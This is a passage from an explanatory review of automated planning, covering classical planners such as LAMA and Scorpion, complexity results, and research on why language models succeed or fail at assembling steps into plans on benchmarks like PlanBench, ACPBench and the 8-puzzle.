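LAMA first looks for any valid plan, then tries to improve it. It uses two heuristics: the number of landmarks still to achieve and a version of FF's estimate. Each has its own open list, and LAMA alternates between the lists so that the search can progress with one heuristic where the other is misleading. It also keeps separate lists for states reached by actions that the heuristics mark as useful. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA takes the next 1,000 states from those lists.

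After greedy search finds a first plan, LAMA runs a series of searches that expand the state with the lowest g + w × h. The weight w starts high, which makes the search greedy, and falls with each round. Each search restarts from the starting state because a plan with a bad beginning is hard to fix by changing its end. Richter and Westphal illustrate this on a grid where the heuristic wrongly favours going left. The first search finds a route of length 6. Continuing that search with a lower weight finds another route of length 6, while restarting with the same lower weight finds the best route, of length 5. LAMA can be stopped at any time and return its best plan so far, but it hasn't proved that plan optimal unless it has exhausted the search space.

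Richter and Westphal also found that FF's heuristic did significantly worse on the 2008 competition tasks when it took action costs into account than when it ignored them. Using landmarks made up for much of the loss.

Scorpion is built for optimal planning and uses A*. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) calls it the best standalone planner in the 2023 competition's optimal track. Scorpion's heuristics come from **abstractions**, simplified versions of the task that treat many different states as one. For a delivery task with two parcels, one abstraction might track only the truck and the first parcel, and another only the truck and the second. Each is small enough to solve completely, and its shortest solution is never longer than the shortest real plan, because every real plan also works in the abstraction.

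Adding the two estimates could give too high a total, since one drive may serve both parcels. Scorpion therefore divides the cost of each action among the abstractions. Its method, saturated cost partitioning, goes through the abstractions in turn, assigning each one only as much of an action's cost as is needed to preserve that abstraction's estimates and leaving the rest for the next.

### How hard planning is in general

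*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A computer can decide this with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, though it may take exponential time, and the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved with polynomial memory. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

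Planning is hard partly because plans can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander shows that limited memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. To check whether a plan can get from one state to another in at most N steps, a program can try every possible halfway state and check each half the same way. This keeps only about log₂ N states in memory at once, or roughly 20 for a million steps, but takes an enormous amount of time. Bylander also turns each step of a memory-limited computer into a STRIPS action, so a planner that could solve every task quickly could also do any computation that fits in that memory quickly.

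Planning is PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that it is still unknown whether the problem becomes NP-complete with one precondition and one effect. Deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is also PSPACE-complete in general.

Individual domains can be much easier. Gupta and Nau proved that in Blocksworld, only the shortest plans are hard to find. In an earlier version of that work, *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991), they note that the shortest plan remains hard to find even when the goal specifies where every block should be. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that valid plans were also easy to find in principle in almost all the benchmark domains of their time. Such domains allow FF to do well despite Bylander's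 result.

Bylander points out that the results do not depend on how a planner works, or even on whether it has an explicit list of actions, so they apply to language models too. Suppose a model always wrote a shortest Blocksworld plan after a reasoning trace whose length grew only polynomially with the number of blocks. The model would then solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A symbolic planner that always finished in polynomial time would do the same. In practice, a planner such as Scorpion runs out of time or memory on some tasks, while a model that always answers quickly must sometimes fail to give a shortest plan.

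Worst-case results like these don't rule out a model or a planner that solves most tasks people care about. They also don't explain a failure to find a valid Blocksworld plan, since Gupta and Nau's simple method always finds one.

### Where planners fail

Some tasks are so hard to ground that a planner fails before its search begins. In *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, Filipe and Behnke (2026) tested planners on 882 hard-to-ground tasks, which typically have more than a thousand objects or include facts that relate three or more objects. When any valid plan counted, the better of two LAMA configurations solved 666 tasks, and Powerlifted, which grounds actions only as it needs them, solved 742. When the plan had to be the shortest, Fast Downward's A* solved at most 216, while Filipe and Behnke's method, which leaves actions ungrounded and uses a SAT solver, solved 463. Avoiding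 grounding does not always help. In one domain, LAMA solved all 312 tasks and Powerlifted solved 286.

In other domains the heuristic gives too little guidance. In Gripper, a robot carries interchangeable balls from one room to another. Helmert and Domshlak's A* search solved six of 20 Gripper tasks with LM-Cut and seven with no heuristic, while Gamer, a planner that processes large sets of states together, solved all 20. In Spanner, a worker walks one way to a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The delete relaxation ignores that a spanner becomes unusable after one use, so in the relaxed task one spanner is enough for every nut, and LM-Cut cannot detect that the worker has walked past too many spanners. In *LeanPlan*'s tests, Scorpion solved 30 of 90 Spanner tasks whether it used its abstractions, LM-Cut or no guidance.

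Those tests allowed five minutes per task. Across ten domains from the 2023 competition, Scorpion's recommended configuration found optimal plans for 221 of 900 tasks, including only 11 of 90 in Blocksworld. It solved 13 of the 595 tasks that had more objects than any practice task for their domain. In Blocksworld, ten times as long may not be enough for an unguided search to handle even one more block, because going from nine blocks to ten multiplies the number of arrangements by almost 13.

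## Why might a language model be unable to assemble steps into a plan?

When a path turns out badly, A* can go back to any state on its open list. A language model has no such list and writes its answer one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on the ones before it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers gave several reasons why this might keep a model from planning even when it knows what every action does. Some of these reasons apply only to models that answer without a reasoning trace, and others only to models trained in one particular way.

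### Small errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More generally, if each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this general argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s when its accuracy per step is p:

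H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points on a one-step test makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that a single error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as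 the task went on, which is worse than the formula predicts. The models made more errors when the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, which suggests that their own earlier mistakes were part of the cause.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 failed when asked to carry out four steps in one turn. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, carried out over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100.

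The second assumption matters even more. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allow for some recovery. If a correct state goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one comes right again with probability at most c, the chance of being right after many steps is at most about

c / (c + ε)

The chance of success falls almost to zero on long tasks if c, the chance of recovering from an error at a given step, is much smaller than ε, the chance of making one. The assumption behind this prediction is that a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. But a model that checks its work can also recover by finding and correcting its errors. If ε is 1 percent and c is 9 percent, the chance of success levels off at 90 percent as the task gets longer.

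Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how much correction can achieve. They gave each move of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

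pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99 percent and k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, which gives a 99 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system did so using fairly small models that were not reasoning models. But the researchers had already divided the task into steps, so the system succeeded at carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

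Models do not always correct their own mistakes without help. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy differed by about 43 percent between the shortest and longest procedures, and models that gave a wrong first answer almost never replaced it with a right one.

The argument applies to any language model, with or without a trace, to the extent that its errors go uncorrected. A detour that the model later undoes, like putting A on B too early in the three-block task, counts as an error only if the plan must be as short as possible. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that the argument is only about failing to execute a plan. If a model has learned to choose good steps, a program that catches mistakes and backtracks could still get a good plan out of it. They were more worried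 that training might never teach the model to choose good steps.

### Training that hides the need to look ahead

Language models usually learn by **teacher forcing**. To train a model on an answer, the training program asks it to predict each token in turn and supplies the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small route-finding problem, the path-star graph, to show how this can go wrong. Several separate arms lead out from one starting point, and the model has to follow the arm that ends at the goal. Here is a small one with two arms:

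```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 2 → 8
```

The prompt lists the six links in random order and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. After the starting point, the model has three numbers to learn:

| Number to predict | Part of the answer supplied | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | None, since 7 leads to both 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | Find the link that starts with 5 |
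| 8 | 7, 5, 2 | Find the link that starts with 2 |

Only the first choice requires looking ahead. The model can make the others by copying from the list of links, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later numbers, so it has to learn the first choice from the first number alone. The easy method is to work backwards from 8 to 2 to 5, but a model that gets one of these hidden steps wrong will usually get the wrong number, with no sign of which step was wrong. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five hidden steps, training might have to search 100,000 combinations.

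Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by training two transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. But on new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time when there are two arms. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, even if the goal was on another arm.

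Training the models to write the route backwards, from goal to start, greatly improved their accuracy, because every step then has only one possible answer. So the models were capable of solving the problem. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) likewise says that such models can represent a solution, but that it is an open question whether teacher forcing can ever teach them one.

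Choosing the first action in the three-block task requires the same kind of foresight. "Unstack C A" and "pick-up B" are both legal, and which one begins a shortest plan depends on the goal. Once a model has the first three actions of that plan, "stack B C" is easy to predict because the hand is holding B and the goal includes B on C.

This argument concerns one training method, teacher forcing on bare answers, and does not show that a language model cannot plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that training on written intermediate steps is a direct way to avoid the problem. A model that writes "8, 2, 5, 7" in its trace has already looked ahead by the time it answers.

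### Learning links without chaining them

In the path-star task, the model gets a new map in every prompt. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers on routes through a single fixed network, which the models had to learn from those routes. Each training example gave a source, a target and a route between them. In testing, the models had to write a route for a new source and target.

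A model can choose the next place on a route if it knows which places are linked to the current one and which of those eventually lead to the target. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with only one layer can store both kinds of fact for a whole network of places. They then asked whether it would learn them.

Suppose the training routes are A→B→C, C→D→E and A→F, and the model has to get from A to E. It has learned that A links to B and F. A person would choose B, because B leads to C and C leads to E through D. But no training route to E goes through B, so training gives the model no basis for choosing B over F.

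For a simplified one-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues proved that training keeps lowering the model's score for any place that never appeared on a training route to a given target, even if it does lead there. Larger models had the same difficulty, and even with six layers, accuracy was usually much lower on pairs of starting points and targets that required joining several pieces of training routes.

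Wang and colleagues explain this limitation largely by how the model is trained, although they describe it as a limitation of current transformer architectures. A model minimises its training error by reproducing how often each next step occurs in the data, so giving any probability to a connection that never occurs there, even a correct one, increases the error. They suggest training on more varied routes or rewarding the model for completing a valid route.

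Later work supports the second suggestion. Under reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that this works better than imitating examples mainly because the model explores. Imitation taught models which places tend to occur together rather than which places lead to which. A drawback of reinforcement learning was that its basic form made the models' answers less varied.

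The ALPINE result therefore applies to models that learn by imitating example routes and answer without writing out their reasoning. It is also more informative about how models recall a network from training than about how they read one in a prompt. A PDDL prompt contains every action the model needs, but Wang and colleagues left networks given in the prompt for future work, along with written reasoning and backtracking.

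### Matching fragments of old solutions

A model might also solve a problem by recognising pieces of it. Dziri and colleagues looked for this in three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. They broke each solution into single operations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a one, and recorded which operations depended on which.

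After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. When it got a new problem right, the chains of operations in its solution had occurred in the training data much more often than when it got one wrong. It had not practised four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3 percent of its correct answers to them came with at least one mistake in the working. This suggests that the model often did not get the answer from the working.

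Dziri and colleagues also offer weaker evidence that models cannot assemble steps. They found that models usually made fewer errors in single operations than they inherited from earlier ones, and took this to mean that models can do single steps but "fail to plan and compose" them. A model that composes steps properly but makes occasional errors would show the same pattern, because one early error can make every later result that depends on it wrong. If the model gets the second of 20 chained steps wrong and performs the other 19 perfectly, it makes one error of its own and inherits 18.

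*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returned to the list problem with the full method written out in the prompt. As the lists got longer, every model's accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The same explanation fitted the results on the Tower of Hanoi, where the discs' labels were shuffled so that models could not recite a memorised solution. These results are evidence against a collapse of reasoning in these two tasks, although following a given method is easier than finding one.

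Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University makes the broadest version of the claim in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He holds that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together likely text from what they have read. He distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan in which they do not interfere with one another. A model asked for a wedding plan can list sensible things to do, but nobody checks whether the steps would work in that order.

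Kambhampati's main evidence comes from changing the names used in planning problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld tasks without an example to follow, but none of the 600 when misleading words replaced the usual names. Models also did better when his group relaxed the domains so that actions no longer interfered with one another, as one would expect if assembling the steps is the hard part.

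The renaming test shows that those models relied heavily on familiar words. They may still have done some planning, since unfamiliar names could also make real planning harder, as they do for people. Kambhampati's account is hard to refute with better scores, because he argues that if training a model on more planning problems improved its results, it would only turn planning into retrieval. But retrieval alone would then have to explain how the newer models tested by Corrêa and colleagues matched strong planners on competition tasks. Those models still did worse after renaming, so they still rely on names to some extent.

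Kambhampati intends his claim to apply to language models in general, but the tests behind it, like those of Dziri and colleagues, used models that predate reasoning models.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati and colleagues also point to how the models are built. They argue that a system that takes "constant time to produce the next token" cannot be reasoning in any principled way. A model takes no longer to answer a very hard yes-or-no question than an easy one.

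A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt adds calculations in parallel but not in sequence. Complexity theorists call the class of problems suited to this kind of computation TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a reasoning trace inside this class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes this as evidence that such a model cannot directly decide whether two points on a map in its prompt are connected. Planning is harder still because the prompt does not list the states.

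A reasoning trace removes the restriction because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a later calculation can build on an earlier one. In Blocksworld, a model can write down the state after every action, so it only has to work out one change at a time instead of the combined effect of 50 actions in a single pass.

How much this adds depends on the length of the trace. In the table, n is the prompt length, and the results hold for idealised transformers that differ somewhat from row to row.

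| Length of trace | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than without a trace |
| Proportional to n | Anything that takes one pass through the input with a fixed amount of memory, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

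These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which proved some of these results, leaves the question of learning to later work.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the reply about traces and answer that step-by-step prompts or training change the original task. This objection is fair when a person supplies the steps, but weaker when a model writes its own trace for an ordinary planning problem. So the argument from fixed computation applies only to models that write no trace, or one too short for the problem.

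Models that write traces of polynomial length are limited too, because Bylander's result makes it unlikely that any model or planner can solve every STRIPS task in polynomial time. A planner can search for exponentially long, and in principle so could a model with no limit on the length of its trace. In practice, planners are much faster and can search through millions of states in the time a model takes to write about a few hundred.

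Some of this difficulty comes from problems like the Tower of Hanoi, whose plans are exponentially long. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) explains that if plans are limited to polynomial length, the problem falls into NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check.

### Learning to check long plans

Even checking a plan can be difficult for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones depends on how the domain's actions work.

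A model can learn this in what the paper calls **well-formed** domains, where no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. The version of Blocksworld described earlier is well-formed. In such a domain, a model can tell whether a fact is true by counting, which transformers do well. In the six-action plan, for example, "A is clear" starts false (0), "unstack C A" adds it (+1), "pick-up A" deletes it (−1), and "stack A B" adds it again (+1). The total is 1, so A is clear at the end. The result also holds for domains without delete effects, where a fact is true if it was true at the start or any action has added it.

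Counting fails when actions can have no effect. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag, and another removes all the red balls. After "add, add, remove", the number of adds minus the number of removes is 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The model has to find the last action that added or removed red balls, however far back it was. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some STRIPS domains of this kind, one should not expect a transformer to learn a method that still works on longer plans. The same is true of some domains with conditional effects.

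The researchers then trained small transformers to check plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains but fell with plan length in the version of the ball domain where actions could have no effect. In Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, the models did no better than chance when the domain used conditional effects. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a well-formed domain, with a separate action for every combination of lights, the models checked the longer plans perfectly.

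Many planning problems are on the favourable side of this divide. For 70 percent of the domains in the 2023 competition's learning track, the official generators produce only well-formed tasks. The proofs assume an idealised form of training and do not cover models that write out a reasoning trace, and such models could record each state instead of counting. The proofs also do not cover finding plans, which Sarrof and colleagues leave to future work.

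## Do models that get single steps right also get whole plans right?

A plan can fail because one of its steps is impossible, or because its steps are all possible but don't lead to the goal. A program that checks each step can catch the impossible ones, but choosing steps that lead to the goal requires search or better foresight. Scores on whole plans don't distinguish the two failures, so researchers have also asked models about single steps, prevented them from choosing impossible steps, and corrected their steps to see whether the plans improved.

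### Early scores on whole plans

In *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, in 18 domains. Each prompt contained two small solved tasks and a larger one to solve. The prompts left out the action descriptions, so Codex had to infer the rules from the names and the two examples.

Codex solved 17 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 99 percent for Fast Downward. It solved all ten Gripper tasks, including one that took 77 actions, but every Gripper task can be solved by repeatedly picking up two balls, moving, and dropping both. It solved no Blocksworld tasks. When random English words replaced the names, its average fell to 7 percent, although its Gripper results hardly changed.

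*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark whose prompts do spell out the rules, in English. Its main test set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. It also has obfuscated versions, including "Mystery" Blocksworld, which uses misleading words for the actions and facts. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared models on the plain and Mystery versions in September 2024. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks each model solved with no worked example in the prompt.

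| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The first two models answer without a separate reasoning trace, while o1-preview was OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1-preview still solved 224 tasks when the names were random strings.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the Mystery names back into ordinary ones. GPT-4 could translate the names and could solve about a third of the ordinary tasks. If it could chain the two skills, it should have recovered most of that score, but it solved only 10 percent of the tasks. This is some of the clearest early evidence of trouble with composition, although chaining a translation and a plan is not quite the same as chaining actions.

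The first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved only 24 percent of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 actions, and most of those it solved took fewer than 28. Of 100 tasks made impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. These figures are more than two years old and predate the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

### Scoring the steps

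PlanBench also tests simpler skills. In one test, the model gets a starting state and a sequence of legal actions and has to describe the resulting state. GPT-4 got 32 percent of these right, slightly less than the 34 percent of tasks for which it wrote a valid plan after one worked example. It often could not follow a plan it was given, so trouble combining steps can't be the only reason its own plans failed.

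That test measures more than single-step accuracy, since the model has to track several actions in a row. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) tested seven models in *What's the Plan?* and found that the average success rate was 80 percent lower after seven actions than after one. The models often put an object in two places at once or ignored an action, for example by describing a door as locked after the plan had unlocked it. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 69 percent over five domains. It also picked the one possible action out of four 71 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent.

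IBM's *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) divides the skills more finely, with seven kinds of question about 13 domains. The correct answers come from planning software. The table shows the percentage of four-option questions that two models answered correctly in October 2024, after seeing two worked examples.

| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is possible now? | 89 | 95 |
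| What will be true after this action? | 90 | 96 |
| Which fact can become true eventually? | 77 | 86 |
| Which action can become possible eventually? | 53 | 85 |
| Is this sequence a valid plan, and if not, what is wrong with it? | 54 | 63 |
| Which actions could this plan do without? | 81 | 89 |
| Which fact must be true at some point in every plan? | 79 | 96 |

Both models did well on the first two rows, the only ones about single steps. They did much worse at judging a whole sequence, which seems to suggest that they could handle single steps but not combine them.

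But a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would get through a ten-action plan only 35 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. GPT-4o solved 36 percent of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld tasks, whose shortest plans take between 2 and 16 actions. The close match is partly luck, because answering multiple-choice questions in 13 domains differs from choosing an action in Blocksworld. Still, a small error rate at each step could explain a score like GPT-4o's without any separate weakness in combining steps.

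A training experiment gives better evidence. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on these seven kinds of question in eight domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Its multiple-choice average in those domains rose from about 20 to 93 percent. They then asked it to write whole plans for tasks from PlanBench. Its Blocksworld score rose from 24 to 44, but its Logistics score rose only from 14 to 15. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentages or numbers of tasks. Either way, the trained model solved at most 15 percent of the Logistics tasks, although it had become good at the elementary judgments. Training on short answers may have made it worse at writing long ones, but this looks more like a failure to combine those judgments into a plan than GPT-4o's result does.

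Supplying possible answers also makes the questions easier. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a harder version of ACPBench in which models must produce the answer themselves. When asked for an action that can never become possible, models were right about 3 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent when they had options to choose from. Accuracy at identifying which actions are currently possible fell to 16 percent, but that question requires a complete list, whereas a model writing a plan needs only one suitable action at a time.

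### Taking illegal moves away

Preventing illegal steps helped Codex only slightly in a 2022 test by Silver and colleagues. Whenever Codex wrote an impossible action, their program substituted the possible action with the most similar wording and let Codex continue. The average success rate rose from 17 to 22 percent, and Codex still solved nothing in ten of the 18 domains. This suggests that illegal steps weren't the only problem, but the substituted actions may not have been useful, and Codex had never seen the rules.

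Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, ran a stricter test in November 2025. They used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. This position takes three moves to solve:

```
1 2 3          1 2 3
4 8 5    →     4 5 6
7   6          7 8
```

The solution is to slide 8 down, 5 left and 6 up. No position needs more than 31 moves, so a search program can easily solve any puzzle. The researchers gave 50 random puzzles of varying difficulty to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them run code.

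When the models had to write out a whole solution, GPT-5-Thinking solved 8 percent with plain instructions and 30 percent when the prompt demonstrated a search method. It solved 68 percent when given up to three more attempts, with feedback and the length of the shortest remaining solution as a hint. Those successes took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens each. No other model got above 18 percent under any condition. Models often failed because they made illegal moves.

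The researchers then had a program list the legal moves. At each turn, the model saw the current position, that list and the previous move, and replied with one tile number. The run ended if the model returned to an earlier position or reached 50 moves. None of the four models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking looped every time. GPT-5-mini more often used up all 50 moves. It averaged about 47 legal moves but made only about six moves of progress, measured by how far the tiles were from their places.

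Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. The models did fail to choose moves that led to the goal, but each move was a separate request, so a model could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It also could not see which earlier positions to avoid, apart from the one it had just left. GPT-5-Thinking did better when it had to work out the legal moves itself, which suggests that the one-move format was part of the problem. A fairer test would supply the legal moves and let the model keep its notes between moves.

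### Correcting single steps

One can also correct a model's mistakes about illegal moves, instead of removing those moves, and see how its plans change. Kumar and Cohen did this in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (February 2026), mainly with DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model. Their simplest task was to find a path on an eight-by-eight grid divided into two rooms joined by one doorway. The prompt included a map.

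With plain prompting, 16 percent of the paths obeyed the rules and none reached the goal. Kumar and Cohen call a path "valid" if it stays on the grid and crosses no walls, whereas a "valid plan" usually must also reach the goal.

The method has the model write its working as a series of small, checkable questions and answers, such as which moves are possible from a particular square. During practice, a program finds the first wrong answer in each attempt and adds the right one to the prompt. After 60 practice problems, 89 percent of the paths on new problems obeyed the rules, and all of those reached the goal. The question-and-answer format alone raised success from 0 to 33 percent, and the corrections produced the rest of the gain. The failures in this task were therefore mostly in single steps, and once the model could identify the possible moves, it could usually find a path to the goal.

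Even without a map, the model reached the goal 63 percent of the time after the same number of practice problems, so it must have learned where the walls were from the corrections. It may therefore not have become better at applying rules in general.

The result was different in Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes through a warehouse and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Corrections raised the share of plans that obeyed the rules from 19 to 46 percent, but the share that solved the puzzle rose only from 13 to 20 percent. With corrections, more than half of the plans that obeyed the rules failed to reach the goal. Kumar and Cohen attribute this to the need to track both worker and box and to look several moves ahead.

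Stronger models gained from the corrections too. On a ten-by-ten maze, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 10 to 74 percent success.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models cannot put many steps together comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. According to Kumar and Cohen, accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain complexity and reached zero on harder puzzles, even when the models had room to write more.

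Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with two main objections. The first was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce. Lawsen found that the models could write a short program that prints all the moves, so they knew the method.

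The other objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot get across if the boat holds only three people, but Apple had counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), a replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports Lawsen on the river crossing. Given only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The objection about length is weaker. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi takes only 255 moves, which fit easily into an answer, and models still had trouble at about that size even when they could give the moves a few at a time.

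So Apple's zeros on the unsolvable crossings and the longest Hanoi puzzles are not evidence of poor reasoning, but accuracy really did fall on medium-sized Hanoi puzzles. Apple also found that accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the complete method, which helps explain the fall. The models therefore failed at carrying out a known procedure rather than discovering one. That fits the later finding in *A model of errors in transformers* that small random errors accumulate, and it counts against Apple's broader suggestion that reasoning collapsed.

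### Which failures lay in the steps?

Errors in single steps are enough to explain the failures in the two-room grid and probably most of those in the Tower of Hanoi. They also explain much of GPT-4's poor performance on PlanBench, since it could not reliably follow a given plan. In Sokoban and in Granite's Logistics plans, the models made fewer mistakes about individual actions but solved hardly any more tasks, so the failures more likely came from combining steps into a plan. Difficulty combining steps also partly explains the 8-puzzle result, subject to the reservation about memory.

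Huang and colleagues looked for a similar division statistically in July 2026. They gave 1,040 questions from the harder ACPBench to open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, then compared formulas for predicting which model would answer which question correctly. The formula that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gives each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two matching difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

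P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A formula that allowed this predicted the answers barely better than one with a single general planning ability.

The first ability mattered most for questions about which actions are possible, what their results are and whether a given plan works, while the second mattered most for questions about what can eventually be reached and what every plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

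In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57 percent of questions about reachable facts correctly by reasoning alone, and 70 percent when given a complete list of what could be reached. When it had to write a program to produce that list, it got only 35 percent right, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. But across all kinds of question, its answer was correct whenever its program explored the right states.

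These models are much smaller than the ones Corrêa and colleagues found competitive with planners, so the second ability may improve at larger scales. A model also does not always need this ability to write a valid plan. For example, it can follow Gupta and Nau's simple recipe for Blocksworld without knowing everything that is reachable. Recognising that a task has no solution is harder without this ability, because the model must rule out every possible sequence of actions.

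## How many planning problems do models now solve without a solver?

In the main comparison between language models and planners, the best model wrote valid plans for 245 of 360 tasks (68 percent), and the best single planner solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues first published this comparison in November 2025, and these figures are from their May 2026 revision.

### The comparison with competition planners

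The study used eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 competition, with 45 new tasks in each, generated using the competition's own ranges of size. New tasks make it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, although it may well have seen the domains. These tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. Depending on the domain, the largest had 477 blocks, 284 children waiting for sandwiches, or 470 lift passengers. LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions.

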